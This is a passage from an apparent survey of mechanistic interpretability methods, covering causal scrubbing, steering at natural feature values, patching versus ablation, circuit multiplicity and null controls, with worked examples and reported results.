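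On the task with two pairs of objects, Geiger and colleagues found that accuracy with rotations is high in the first layer and falls to chance by the third, which suggests that the network has finished using the separate comparisons by then. With flexible maps, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer. The algorithm that stores the first object still scored about 50% with these maps, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the limited size of their map.

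So an alignment is informative only if the map is restricted, for example to rotations. During the training of the largest Pythia model, the accuracy of rotations rose roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task, whereas the most flexible map scored almost perfectly from the start. But using only rotations means assuming that the network stores the variable in a linear subspace. Even rotations sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, so they may also contribute part of the answer.

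A second restriction is to require the map to generalise. When Sutter and colleagues trained a flexible map on one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy was low. They also suggest reporting how accuracy changes with the map's complexity, as researchers have done with probes, but there is no agreed rule for how much complexity to allow. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, which they cite, found that a single network can match several algorithms, so a successful alignment with one doesn't rule out the others.

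### Steering and natural values

A simpler way to test a feature is steering, which means adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the activation. Successful steering shows that later layers respond to the direction, but it is weak evidence that the model uses the feature, because the model may not normally vary its activations along that direction. In the three-value network, raising the idle value from 0 to 2 changes the output by 4, even though this value is 0 on every input and so plays no part in the computation.

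In *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (October 2026), Che and Li found a gap of this kind in Google's Gemma 2 2B. Earlier researchers had identified two SAE features in the model, one more active on the names of entities it knows and the other on names it doesn't. Che and Li confirmed that steering with the unknown-entity feature has a strong effect. On 400 questions about unknown entities, steering raised the share that the model declined to answer from 33% to 79%.

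Steering had added a vector about twice as long as the activation. At the last token of the name, the feature normally had a median reading of 4.8 and a maximum of 31.7, but steering pushed it to about 118. Che and Li took another 400 questions and set the feature at that token to 15.5, which is high but natural. The share of unanswered questions rose only from 37% to 38.5%, well within the margin of error. Setting the feature to 118 raised the share to 49%. The original steering had produced a higher share, 79%, presumably because it also changed the tokens after the name.

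To measure what a feature does at natural values, Che and Li pair each target prompt, which tends to show the behaviour, with a comparison prompt, which tends not to. The natural contrast is the difference in behaviour between them. They then define three fractions:

- **Installation.** Copy the feature's value from the target into the comparison. The fraction is the share of the natural contrast that appears.
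- **Removal.** Copy the value from the comparison into the target. The fraction is the share of the natural contrast that disappears.
- **Rescue.** Edit the target run at an earlier layer so that both the feature and the behaviour change, then restore the feature's natural value further on. The fraction is the share of the earlier edit's effect that this reverses.

Installation measures whether the feature is sufficient. A high value for removal or rescue is evidence that the model uses it.

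For example, Che and Li defined a direction as the average difference between Llama 3.1 8B's activations for known and unknown entities. Llama declined to answer 120 of 400 questions about known entities and 299 of 400 about unknown ones, a natural contrast of 179. Installing the "unknown" values on the known-entity questions raised refusals from 120 to 280, or 160/179 = 0.89 of the contrast. Removing those values on the unknown-entity questions lowered refusals only from 299 to 287, or 12/179 = 0.07. An edit at an earlier layer lowered refusals from 299 to 249, and restoring the direction brought them back up to 262, a rescue fraction of 13/50 = 0.26.

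| Representation | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, unknown-entity feature | 0.12 | 0.07 | Not tested |
| Gemma, known-entity feature | 0.05 | 0.20 | Not tested |
| Gemma, direction | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Llama, direction | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Pythia, verb agreement features, written along their directions | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Pythia, the same features, matched to the SAE's readings | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.56 |

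The two Gemma features transfer little of the contrast. With only 148 pairs, the estimates are imprecise, and the installation fraction for the unknown-entity feature could be anywhere from −0.10 to 0.34. A separate experiment with 500 pairs gives clearer evidence about the known-entity feature. Gemma was 11.2 percentage points more accurate when a question used a common name, such as "Battlefield Play4Free", than when it used a rare one, such as "BFP4F". Copying the whole residual stream at the name from the common version to the rare one recovered 10.6 of those points, but copying only the feature's value lowered accuracy by 0.2 points, so this feature doesn't carry what helps the model at that token.

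Setting a representation to a value it naturally takes can have a large effect when the representation does carry the behaviour. In Gemma, setting a direction for refusing instructions to its usual value on refused prompts, at one token, raised refusals by 29 percentage points. Removing the direction at the same token lowered refusals by 6 points, while removing it at every layer and token lowered them by 45. A small effect from removing a direction in one place may mean that the model has the same information elsewhere.

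This could also be true of the Llama direction, which is nearly sufficient but hardly necessary, as one input of an OR gate would be. But its low rescue fraction doesn't fit, because restoring one input of an OR gate should be enough. The Gemma direction has the opposite pattern, and all three of its fractions are what we would expect from one input of an AND gate. The rescue result is weak evidence, since it rests on 2 answers out of 22.

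Verb agreement is the clearest success. Che and Li used 147 SAE features that help a small Pythia model choose "is" after "The nurse" and "are" after "The nurses". They tested these features on 232 pairs with nouns that weren't used to select them. Installing the features and removing them each accounted for about 95% of the contrast in the verbs' scores.

But these results depend on how the values are written into the model. The simplest method adds each feature's direction, multiplied by the desired change in its strength. Because the directions overlap, the SAE's encoder then gives slightly different readings from the ones requested. Che and Li also searched for a change to the residual stream that makes the readings match almost exactly. This lowered installation from 0.95 to 0.80 and rescue from 0.88 to 0.56, because later layers receive the residual stream and not the encoder's readings.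 With either method, the right verb scored higher in about 99% of the installed runs, so counting only right and wrong answers would not have revealed the difference.

Natural values don't guarantee a natural activation, as with the synthetic sums of SAE features. In the three-value network, the illusory patch sets the diagonal to its exact value from the donor run, but the resulting combination is one that no input produces. Che and Li acknowledge this limit, although they worked in the residual stream, where the illusion is less likely.

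## Causal scrubbing

An interchange intervention swaps one variable and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Causal scrubbing makes every swap that a hypothesis allows at once, and if the hypothesis is right, the behaviour should stay the same. Lawrence Chan and colleagues introduced the method in 2022 in *Causal Scrubbing*. Researchers at Redwood Research, the AI safety organisation behind the work, wanted a standard test that would give a single score for a whole explanation.

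### Two graphs and a correspondence

A hypothesis in causal scrubbing has three parts:

1. **The model's graph.** Its nodes are the model's computations, and its arrows show which outputs each computation reads. Researchers can rewrite this graph, for example by splitting a sum into its terms, as long as the output stays the same on every input.
2. **The interpretation's graph.** This is a simpler graph of the algorithm that the model is supposed to follow.
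3. **The correspondence.** This matches each node of the interpretation to a node of the model. Model nodes without a match are irrelevant under the hypothesis.

The correspondence implies only that two inputs are interchangeable at a node if the interpretation has the same value there for both. It doesn't specify what any activation looks like.

In Redwood's small example, a model receives three numbers and determines whether the first or the second is above 3. The hypothesis is that component A checks whether the first number is above 3, component B checks the second, and component D outputs "yes" if either number is. Under this hypothesis, component C and the third number don't matter.

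In the inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), the first number is above 3, so A's activation on one can replace its activation on the other. B's activations are not interchangeable, because the second number is above 3 only in (5, 6, 7).

The algorithm applies this rule at every node, working backwards from the output. A run for (5, 6, 7), where the right answer is "yes", could go like this:

1. D should output "yes", so draw a random input that also has the answer "yes", such as (8, 0, 4).
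2. On (8, 0, 4), A's check succeeds and B's fails. Draw a separate input for each component with the same result, such as (6, 2, 9) for A and (1, 3, 5) for B.
3. A should depend only on the first number, so keep the 6 and take the other two numbers from another random input. A then runs on (6, 4, 8), for example. In the same way, B keeps the 3 and runs on (9, 3, 0).
4. C shouldn't matter, so run it on any random input, such as (2, 9, 1).
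5. Let D combine the three activations, and compare its output with the right answer for (5, 6, 7).

The model has received none of the original numbers, but if the hypothesis is right, D still outputs "yes". The researchers repeat this for many inputs and average the model's prediction error, called the loss.

Suppose that B outputs "yes" only when the second number is above 3 and the first is not. The model still gets every answer right because A covers the remaining cases. Ablating C wouldn't reveal the mistake in the hypothesis. But scrubbing will sometimes draw an input like (1, 9, 4) in the first step, where only B's check should succeed. B keeps the 9 and receives its first number from another input. If that number is above 3, B outputs "no", and so does the model. If all numbers from 0 to 9 are equally likely, this error occurs in about 14% of runs.

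Each path through the interpretation gets its own inputs, so in the worst case computation grows exponentially with the size of the interpretation.

### The bracket checker

The score is the recovered fraction, calculated from the loss:

loss recovered = (shuffled − scrubbed) / (shuffled − intact)

The shuffled loss is the loss after randomly pairing the model's outputs with the right answers to other inputs. *Causal scrubbing* notes in its appendix that this is worse than the loss from a well-calibrated guess made without any information. A model that is usually right can get a low loss by giving confident answers, but shuffling makes many of those answers wrong, and confident mistakes add a lot to the loss.

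Researchers at Redwood Research first applied the method to a small transformer that decides whether a sequence of up to 40 brackets is balanced. It has three layers with two attention heads each. They tested three claims:

1. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 check that the sequence starts with an open bracket and has as many open brackets as closed ones. Head 2.1 checks that the nesting depth never becomes negative.
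2. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 read only the first bracket's position. There they find the bracket itself and the overall proportion of open brackets, which head 0.0 has written along one direction.
3. Head 2.1 reads every position and looks for one where the depth, counted from the right, is negative.

| Claims tested | Loss recovered | Sequences classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93% | 91% |
| 1 and 2 | 88% | 87% |
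| 1 and 3 | 84% | 88% |
| All three | 72% | 82% |

The score falls as the claims become more specific because each new claim allows more swaps. The full hypothesis combines up to 51 inputs in one run, 42 of them for head 2.1. That head responds to a failure at any position, so a single misleading activation can make the model classify a balanced sequence as unbalanced.

These percentages look better than they are. About 26% of the sequences were balanced, so a model that ignored the brackets and always gave a 26% chance of balance would have a loss of about 0.57. With a shuffled loss of 4.30 and an intact loss near zero, that model would recover 87% of the loss. The accuracy figures support the hypothesis better, since always answering "unbalanced" would be right only 74% of the time. The scores are therefore more useful for comparing hypotheses than for judging how good a single hypothesis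 is.

The second claim also includes something close to a constructive test. The researchers wrote a formula for head 0.0's output as a function of the proportion of open brackets, and split the real output into the formula's value and a remainder. They then replaced the remainder with one from a random input. The score was 88%, the same as without the formula. But when they replaced the head's entire output on these paths with its output on a random input, the score only fell to 84%, so this part of the hypothesis could change the score by just four points.

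### Revising the explanation of induction heads

*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, a companion post, tested a well-known explanation of how transformers continue repeated text. The model had two layers with eight attention heads each and no MLPs. Its tokenizer splits "Dursley" into "D", "urs" and "ley". If the name has already occurred, the model can predict "ley" after the second "urs". In the simple explanation, this takes two steps:

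1. A previous token head in the first layer records at "ley" that "urs" came just before.
2. At the second "urs", an induction head in the second layer finds the token with this record and copies "ley" to the output.

For the induction head, this means the key comes only from the previous token head, while the query and the value come directly from the token vectors. The researchers tested these three claims separately, then together. As the baseline, they ran the model's two induction heads on an unrelated text, which raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213. The percentages are shares of this gap, so they cannot be compared with those for the bracket checker.

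The claim about the value recovered 90%, the claim about the key 79%, and the claim about the query 51%. Together they recovered only 35%. The researchers then revised the explanation several times:

| Version | What changed | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Simple explanation | | 35% |
| Revision 1 | All first-layer heads can contribute information about the current or previous token, but with attention weights from another text | 62% |
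| Revision 2 | The keys and queries can use the last three tokens | 76% |
| Revision 3 | For keys and queries, the previous token head and three other first-layer heads run normally | 91% |
| Revision 4 | As in revision 2, but for queries the three other heads act as if they attended only to the current token | 86% |
| Revision 5 | As in revision 4, but for keys the previous token head's attention comes from a text where it is equally typical or atypical | 89% |

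The first three revisions let more information through, so the score unsurprisingly rose. Revision 3 has the best score, but it leaves four heads largely unexplained. Revision 4 scores five points lower but makes a more specific claim about three of them. These heads attend to every earlier copy of the current token, such as all the places where "Democratic" occurs. A first-layer head reads the same vector from each copy, so attending only to the current token should give nearly the same output. The researchers calculated that output. For the difference between it and the real output, they used the value from another text, as they had done with the formula for head 0.0.

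All of these scores cover only tokens after which repetition tends to help predict what comes next. Scores were lower when the researchers included every token.

### Errors that cancel out

*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* tested the method on small programs whose workings were known. One program added four digits in a fixed order, and the researchers scored all 24 possible orders as hypotheses. The correct order had no error, and neither did the same order with the first two digits swapped, since their sum is the same either way. The remaining orders scored worse the more steps they got wrong. So the score can rank hypotheses sensibly when the program does its task perfectly.

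A false hypothesis can pass when the model makes mistakes. Suppose a model receives two bits and should output 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same, but it always returns the first bit. The hypothesis is that it returns the second bit, so scrubbing can swap any two inputs with the same second bit.

| Input | Right answer | Model's answer | Error | Inputs that scrubbing draws | Average error after scrubbing |
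|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 00 or 10 | 0.5 |
| 01 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 01 or 11 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 00 or 10 | 0.5 |
| 11 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 01 or 11 | 0.5 |

Scrubbing makes two answers worse and two better, and the average error stays at 0.5. *Practical Pitfalls* counts this as 100% of the loss recovered, although the fraction isn't really defined here, because shuffling the answers also gives an error of 0.5 and so there is no gap to recover.

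The second example doesn't have this problem. A model adds up a list of numbers but always returns 2 too much. The last number is either 1 or −1, and the hypothesis is that the model ignores it. Scrubbing replaces the last number with a random one. Half the time it stays the same, and the error is still 2. In a quarter of cases a 1 becomes −1, which lowers the model's answer by 2 and the error to 0. In the remaining quarter a −1 becomes 1, and the error is 4. The average error is still 2, while shuffled answers give an error of 6, so the false hypothesis recovers exactly 100%.

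With squared errors, the average would rise from 4 to 6, and the hypothesis would no longer get a perfect score.

A false hypothesis can even make a model look better than it is. The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* describes a game in which the model is asked to guess a bit that it can't calculate. In easy rounds, a right guess earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 1. In hard rounds, a right guess earns 10 and a wrong one loses 20. The model can also answer "I don't know" for 0 points. It guesses in easy rounds and declines in hard ones, which earns an average of 0.25 points per round if both kinds are equally common.

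The hypothesis is that the model outputs its guess in easy rounds and the right answer in hard ones. For a hard round, scrubbing can then draw an easy round in which the model guessed the bit that is right for the hard one. It does so half the time, so the scrubbed model earns 5 points per hard round. The score on easy rounds falls a little, but the average score across all rounds rises to about 2.6 points. The information about the right answers comes from the hypothesis, which uses them to decide which rounds are interchangeable.

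### Other mistakes that scrubbing can miss

If two features always occur together in the data, they allow the same swaps, and the score can't show which one the model uses. Features that usually occur together cause a milder version of the problem. In the first version of the bracket hypothesis, heads 1.0 and 2.0 only compared the numbers of open and closed brackets. That version recovered 88% of the loss, so it wasn't obvious that anything was missing. Adding the check that the sequence starts with an open bracket raised the score to 93%.

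A hypothesis can also be too general to identify the algorithm. Quicksort and mergesort return the same sorted list by different steps, so a hypothesis with a single node for "sort the list" passes whichever of the two the model uses. Scrubbing can detect that the model uses mergesort if the hypothesis includes the intermediate steps of quicksort. *Practical Pitfalls* warns that two programs that agree on all the test data may behave very differently on other inputs.

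As with ablation, leaving out parts that work against the right answer, such as the negative name mover heads, can also raise the score. Redwood Research points out that this gain can hide a loss caused by leaving something else out of the hypothesis.

Scrubbing can also make random errors smaller. Suppose two parts of a model always make the same error, so their total error is twice as large as either one's. If the hypothesis treats the parts as unrelated, scrubbing takes their activations from different inputs, and their errors partly cancel, which halves the variance of the total error.

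### Stricter versions of the test

The simplest remedy is to look at the loss on individual inputs. In the example with the sum, the error should always be 2, so errors of 0 and 4 reveal the problem. A commenter on *Practical Pitfalls* suggested going further and comparing the scrubbed model's outputs directly with the intact model's, without using the right answers.

A reply in the same discussion objected that this would require explaining the model's random errors as well as its successes. For example, two features that share a neuron interfere with each other, and an explanation of why the model performs well shouldn't have to reproduce all of this interference. The commenter answered that what looks like noise on one set of inputs may come from a component that matters on another. They disagree about what the explanation is for. If we want to predict how the model will behave on new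 inputs, we have a reason to care about components that don't affect the average now.

Comparing outputs wouldn't catch every omission either. If a model computes sin(x) + sin(x) − sin(x) and a hypothesis includes only the first term, scrubbing leaves every output unchanged as long as it draws the other two terms from the same input, because they cancel.

The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* proposes an adversary who can add details to the hypothesis. Scrubbing then makes only the swaps that both the original hypothesis and the addition allow. If an addition changes the score considerably, the original hypothesis left out something important.

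This works for the model that returns the first bit. The adversary adds the claim that 01 and 11 are not interchangeable, so both inputs keep their original wrong answers. The other two inputs are still wrong half the time, so the average error rises from 0.5 to 0.75. Such additions do not change the error under the true hypothesis, because the model gives the same answer to any two inputs with the same first bit.

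It doesn't work for the sum with an offset, where each error equals 2 plus the new last number minus the old one. However the adversary groups the inputs, the differences between the new and old numbers average zero within each group, so the average error stays at 2. To raise it, the adversary also needs to be able to choose the swaps. If the last number always becomes 1, half of the errors are 2 and half are 4, so the average is 3. Another commenter on *Practical Pitfalls* suggested choosing the worst swap in this way and noted that it isn't equivalent to adding details.

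The adversary is still more of a proposal than a working method. Redwood's researchers didn't know how to combine two hypotheses that divide the model into incompatible graphs. They also had no settled way to reward specific explanations over vague ones.

### Cases that the data doesn't contain

Causal scrubbing can't test a hypothesis at a node if no other input has the same value there. It can then draw only the original input, so nothing changes at that node and the hypothesis passes. Redwood Research gives the example of a text with a particular first name at tokens 12, 45 and 317 and a particular surname at tokens 13, 46 and 234, which is probably the only such text on the web. In the extreme case, an interpretation that treats every input as different allows no swaps and recovers 100% of the loss.

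Continuous features cause the same difficulty, since scrubbing requires exactly equal values. If a component records a proportion, an input with a proportion of 0.501 can't replace one with 0.500. The researchers tried a version in which hypotheses make some swaps more likely than others, but it raised problems they hadn't solved.

A built activation doesn't need a matching input. Feng and Steinhardt, for example, built working labels that no run had produced.

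Building activations from scratch requires a formula, whereas causal scrubbing only requires a claim about which inputs are alike. The bracket hypothesis included a formula for head 0.0 but none for the signals that head 2.1 reads, and scrubbing could test both parts. Scrubbing also starts from activations on real inputs, although it may combine them in ways that no single input would produce. When inputs are easy to generate, as with sequences of brackets, researchers may be able to create the missing cases instead of building activations.

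### A method known for its negative results

In a comment on the original post a few months after publication, one of the researchers wrote of the scores, "I don't really know what those numbers mean." A score of 95% would have suggested that an explanation was basically correct. With lower scores, the researcher couldn't tell whether an explanation was missing minor details or was too incomplete to be useful. The researcher proposed judging explanations by whether they help with a practical task, such as finding inputs that fool the model.

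Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's creators, later wrote in a review under Redwood Research's post that the work's core contribution was negative results about interpretability. The tests had shown that induction heads were less simple than many people claimed, and had given mediocre results for the indirect object circuit. Redwood stopped working on interpretability a few months later, which Shlegeris was glad about. Shlegeris doubted that anyone had ever produced a very faithful explanation of a model larger than a toy, or would be able to, but still considered the score the most reasonable measure of how much an explanation covers.

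Shlegeris gave several reasons why few researchers had adopted the method: it is moderately annoying to implement, it makes explanations look bad, and researchers in the field don't put much effort into checking whether their explanations are faithful.

One reply agreed with much of this but listed some successful uses. Its author had tested explanations of small networks trained on modular arithmetic, and the explanations held up quite well. Other researchers had used similar tests to confirm their solutions to interpretability puzzles. These examples all involve toy models, so they are compatible with Shlegeris's pessimism about larger ones.

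Another commenter worried that causal scrubbing is too strict a test of whether a circuit is real. The reply under *Practical Pitfalls* was that it isn't, because a hypothesis implies that all the swaps it allows are harmless, and it can't be entirely true if some of them aren't. That seems right, but it doesn't settle how much a partly true explanation is worth. The simple explanation of induction heads recovered only 35%, yet several of the revisions extended it instead of replacing it.

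Barez and colleagues describe causal scrubbing and interchange interventions as two popular ways to check causal claims about a model. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) treats causal scrubbing as a stricter standard than activation patching and applies the same causal principle to transformers trained on artificial sequences whose generating process is known exactly.

### Circuits in weight-sparse transformers

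Causal scrubbing has become a standard of comparison for weight-sparse transformers, which are trained with most of their weights forced to zero so that each neuron has only a few connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained such models on Python code. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do the task when they held everything else at its average value.

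These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall prediction error. One of them, which chooses the right quotation mark to close a string, has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Ablating the circuits severely damaged performance on their tasks. In another circuit, the model seemed to measure how deeply a list is nested by averaging over the preceding text. If so, a very long list should dilute the signal and cause errors, and the full model did make mistakes on long lists.

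Even so, Gao and colleagues write that full confidence in the circuits will require some variant of causal scrubbing. They acknowledge that the circuits don't fully meet its standard, which is much harder to satisfy than mean ablation's.

In *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained similar models on simple stories and also found small circuits that looked interpretable. But the same search found a circuit of about 30 nodes for a nonsense task, continuing with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. This circuit was right more than 95% of the time. The equivalent task with "he" and "she" needed about 10 nodes. So the search can assemble a circuit for a behaviour that the model presumably never learned.

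Some nodes also had different roles in the circuit and in the full model. In one circuit, a node detected the gender of the first person mentioned and adjusted the scores of "him" and "her" accordingly. In the full model, the same node's activation at the final token didn't depend on that person's gender. Causal scrubbing would probably expose this mismatch because it keeps the rest of the model active with information from other inputs, whereas the node acquired its new role when the rest of the model was unusually inactive.

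Causal scrubbing might not have caught another of Drori's failures. The task was to complete sentences such as "when Rita was at the store, Leo urged" with the pronoun for the first person. The two people always had different genders in the sentences used to search for circuits, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun for the gender opposite to the second person's. On sentences with two people of the same gender, the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81%, but many of the circuits gave it almost none. Scrubbing with only the original sentences couldn't distinguish a circuit that uses the first person's gender from one that reverses the second person's, because both would choose the same pronoun.

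Drori replaced the removed nodes with zeros, whereas Gao and colleagues used averages. Using zeros gave smaller circuits but may also have made them less faithful. The results are therefore stronger evidence against the search method than against any particular circuit in the original study. Drori considers causal scrubbing a step in the right direction but possibly too strict. A commenter suggests removing random or adversarially chosen subsets of the supposedly irrelevant nodes. A circuit that works only because certain removals cancel each other out would then fail. The adversary would have to use the same subset for a whole batch of inputs, because otherwise it could exploit random noise to make even a faithful circuit fail.

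## Where the tests agree and where they disagree

Drori's circuits could do their tasks with the rest of the model switched off, but some would probably have failed causal scrubbing. When two tests disagree like this, both can be right, because they often measure different things. Activation patching and ablation are the clearest example.

### Differences and amounts

Suppose a component adds 3 to an answer's score in the donor run and 0 in the recipient run. Copying its activation into the recipient raises the score by 3, but setting it to zero there changes nothing. If the component adds 3 in both runs, copying changes nothing, but setting it to zero lowers the score by 3.

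Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves the general rule. Patching changes the score by the donor's contribution minus the recipient's, while ablation takes away the recipient's contribution. Neither number puts a limit on the other. The proof assumes that:

- each component adds fixed directions to the residual stream, with strengths that depend on the input;
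- removing one component leaves the others' contributions unchanged;
- the decision depends on a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream.

Under these assumptions, a component can be sufficient without being necessary even if nothing compensates for its loss. Suppose the model answers "yes" when its score is above 0, and the score is the sum of two components that each contribute 1 in the donor run and −0.5 in the recipient run. The donor's score is then 2 and the recipient's is −1. Patching either component from the donor into the recipient raises the recipient's score to 0.5 and flips the answer. Removing either component from the recipient raises the score only to −0.5, so the answer stays the same. Neither component has responded to the other's removal, though a researcher might attribute this pattern to self-repair.

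Khemais found a similar mismatch in a small transformer trained to look up values by their keys. A marker in the prompt showed whether the next token was the key or a fixed substitute. Copying one MLP's output between the two formats closed 104% of the gap in the median case and flipped 85% of the answers. But when Khemais edited the weights to remove the relevant directions from that MLP, the model still got 57% of answers right. Nearly all its errors came from treating the substitute as the real key, so the edit had removed the decoding step but not the lookup.

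The second assumption often fails in real transformers because removing a head also changes the input to the MLP in the same layer. Across 39 ablations in five networks, the additive model's predictions tended to be less accurate when these indirect effects were larger (rank correlation −0.83).

In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) found neurons in Qwen3-0.6B that contribute nearly the same amount on every input tested. Setting 12 such neurons to zero lowered the logit difference on multiple-choice questions about capital cities by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons made almost no difference. But replacing the 12 neurons' values with their values on other capital questions also changed almost nothing. The model relies on their steady output, and there is no sign that they carry information about a particular country. Someone who had only compared them with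 random neurons could easily have concluded that they store the capital.

The opposite mismatch occurs in GPT-2 small's first MLP. *Beyond Importance* (Guo, Du and Chen, 2026) compared zeroing a component's output at the last token of factual prompts with swapping in its output from another prompt. This MLP ranked only ninth of 24 components by the effect of zeroing it, but first by the paper's method, which compares the two effects. In one example, the model was given "Yahoo! Tech is owned by", and swapping in the MLP's output from "Cologne Carnival can be found in" moved the right answer from first place to 95th.

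A wrong activation can do more damage than no activation simply because it gives later layers wrong information. But Guo, Du and Chen also found that the swap's effect depended on what the two prompts shared. Their measure of the effect was 0.214 when the prompts differed in both subject and relation (such as ownership or location), 0.172 when they shared the subject, and 0.081 when they shared the relation. This suggests that the MLP mainly passes on what kind of fact the prompt calls for.

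Even the two directions of patching can give different results. Under Khemais's assumptions, restoring a component in a broken run and breaking it in an intact run have effects of the same size. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that in general

effect of breaking = effect of restoring + interaction

where the interaction measures how far the component's effect depends on the rest of the model. For one input of an OR gate, restoring has an effect of 1 and breaking has an effect of 0, so the interaction is −1. For an AND gate, the effects are 0 and 1, so the interaction is +1.

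On the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, breaking attention heads one at a time and restoring them one at a time ranked the heads similarly when the broken prompt swapped the names (a rank correlation of 0.92), but much less so when it used three unrelated names (0.51). In GPT-2 medium, the correlation fell to 0.15. Breaking understated the backup name movers, and restoring nearly missed the duplicate token and previous token heads. Most programs compiled into transformers had no interaction, so a method that does well on such benchmarks may still give misleading results in trained models.

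### Agreement on the helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark's two main tests of the number helix agree. Inserting an activation built from the helix preserved most of GPT-J's ability to add, and deleting the helix's dimensions hurt that ability about as much as deleting the whole activation.

Each result covers a weakness in the other. Deleting the helix could have hurt addition by pushing the activation off-distribution, but the built activation shows that the helix carries numbers in a form the model can add. The built activation could have worked even if the real one also stored the number in another form, but the model could not add well using what remained after the helix was deleted.

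This agreement covers only addition, and only the activation at the number's own token, so it doesn't settle how the model adds.

### Why passing every test doesn't single out one explanation

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues counted the explanations that fit networks small enough to search almost exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits in this network that each computed XOR perfectly on their own.

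They then tried to describe each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate and found an average of 536 consistent descriptions per circuit. For example, suppose a neuron's value is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. The neuron computes OR if we count values above 0.5 as "on", and AND if we count only values above 1.5.

Starting from the algorithm didn't single out one explanation either. Méloux and colleagues took only two algorithms for XOR and looked for groups of neurons that could represent their steps. They found 159 ways to match an algorithm to the network that passed every interchange intervention, including matches for both algorithms.

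As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit-based explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. Networks that had to compute several gates at once had fewer explanations, perhaps because they had less spare capacity. Even when only the simplest explanations were kept, more than one remained.

With only two binary inputs, explanations have few chances to make different predictions, so these counts don't apply directly to language models. But *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that a language model can also have several equally faithful circuits with little overlap. The number of possible circuits grows so quickly with the size of the model that some must produce nearly the same scores, and a small difference doesn't change a clear-cut answer.

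Yavuz found something similar for a riddle in which the model must first identify Simba, the main character of *The Lion King*, to reach the answer "Scar". Copying the values of 12 neurons from a question about the main character made Qwen3-1.7B answer "Simba", but four of those neurons were enough. Across three small models, copying 12 neurons changed the preferred answer on 28 of 32 such questions. For 17 of the 28, two non-overlapping sets of neurons were each enough to change the answer. It would therefore be wrong to call the 12 neurons *the* mechanism, even though copying their values can change the answer.

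Circuits with different connections can perform the same computation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) extracted 75 sequence-copying circuits from five Pythia models, using tokens that ranged from common to rare. The circuits had different connections, but they also worked on the tokens used to extract the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Makou and colleagues conclude that the differences are mostly by-products of the search for circuits.

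*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) compared circuits produced by different defensible choices of method and found that they are not functionally interchangeable. When two circuits pass the same tests, researchers should therefore look for an input or an intervention on which their predictions differ, so that an experiment can decide between them. If none exists, the choice of circuit may not matter for predicting the model's behavior.

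### What each kind of evidence supports

Joshi and colleagues argue that interpretability claims often go further than the evidence. They distinguish three levels and illustrate them with a model that refuses some requests:

1. **Association.** A probe can predict refusal from an activation, whether or not the model uses that information.
2. **Intervention.** Changing the activation makes the model refuse more often. This shows that the change has an effect under the tested conditions, but not that the activation is the model's only mechanism for refusal, or that the change will work against new jailbreaks.
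3. **Counterfactual.** A jailbreak succeeded, and a particular change to the activation would have made the model refuse that same prompt. This is a claim about a single run, and it doesn't automatically extend to other prompts.

In their view, if patching a component changes the average behaviour, this shows only that the component is sufficient to shift it. They place necessity on the third level because it concerns what would have happened on a given input without the component. Showing uniqueness requires further evidence that rules out other pathways.

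This seems stricter than necessary for a neural network, because researchers can rerun the same prompt with the component removed. Joshi and colleagues' more important point is that the answer depends on what researchers hold fixed. Removing the name movers does little if the backup heads can respond. It may do much more if researchers hold those heads at their original outputs. Both results are correct, but they support different claims about necessity.

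Joshi and colleagues also classified 186 claims in 50 papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. They judged a claim's strength partly by its verb, so a claim using "encodes", for example, could count as counterfactual. Some researchers may mean less by that word, so the result is better evidence of ambiguous language than of false findings.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a finer scale for claims about features. Its six levels range from the presence of a feature in an activation to an explanation of the network's computation. Claims near the top require an intervention.

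### Random features as controls

If a test accepts nonsense, passing it is weak evidence for any other candidate. Researchers can check for this with null controls, which are candidates they know to be empty or wrong. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) examines what these controls can and can't detect.

One experiment compared two tests of proposed mappings from one model's activations to another's. The first test accepted a mapping if it reconstructed the second model's activations well or if the two sets of activations had a high similarity score. But the similarity score doesn't depend on the mapping, so it stayed high even after a random rotation had ruined it. This test accepted 12 of 20 null mappings. A stricter test disturbed the first model, used the mapping to carry the disturbance over to the second, and compared the effects on their outputs. It rejected all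 the null mappings and accepted the genuine ones.

The null controls in the second experiment gave a result that looked more reassuring than it was. The experiment labelled each SAE feature in two Pythia models with the next token that was most over-represented when the feature was active. A label counted as good if that token was more than four times as common as usual. All 16 null features failed this test, including random directions, scrambled features, noisy copies of real features and features that were almost never active.

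But a label implies more than a correlation. If a feature represents the concept in its label, removing the feature should hurt predictions of that concept more than other predictions. This was true of only 45% of the 405 testable features with good labels, compared with 0.5% of control features with similar activity but different labels. So the labels are informative, but rejecting random features didn't show that the labels described what the accepted features do.

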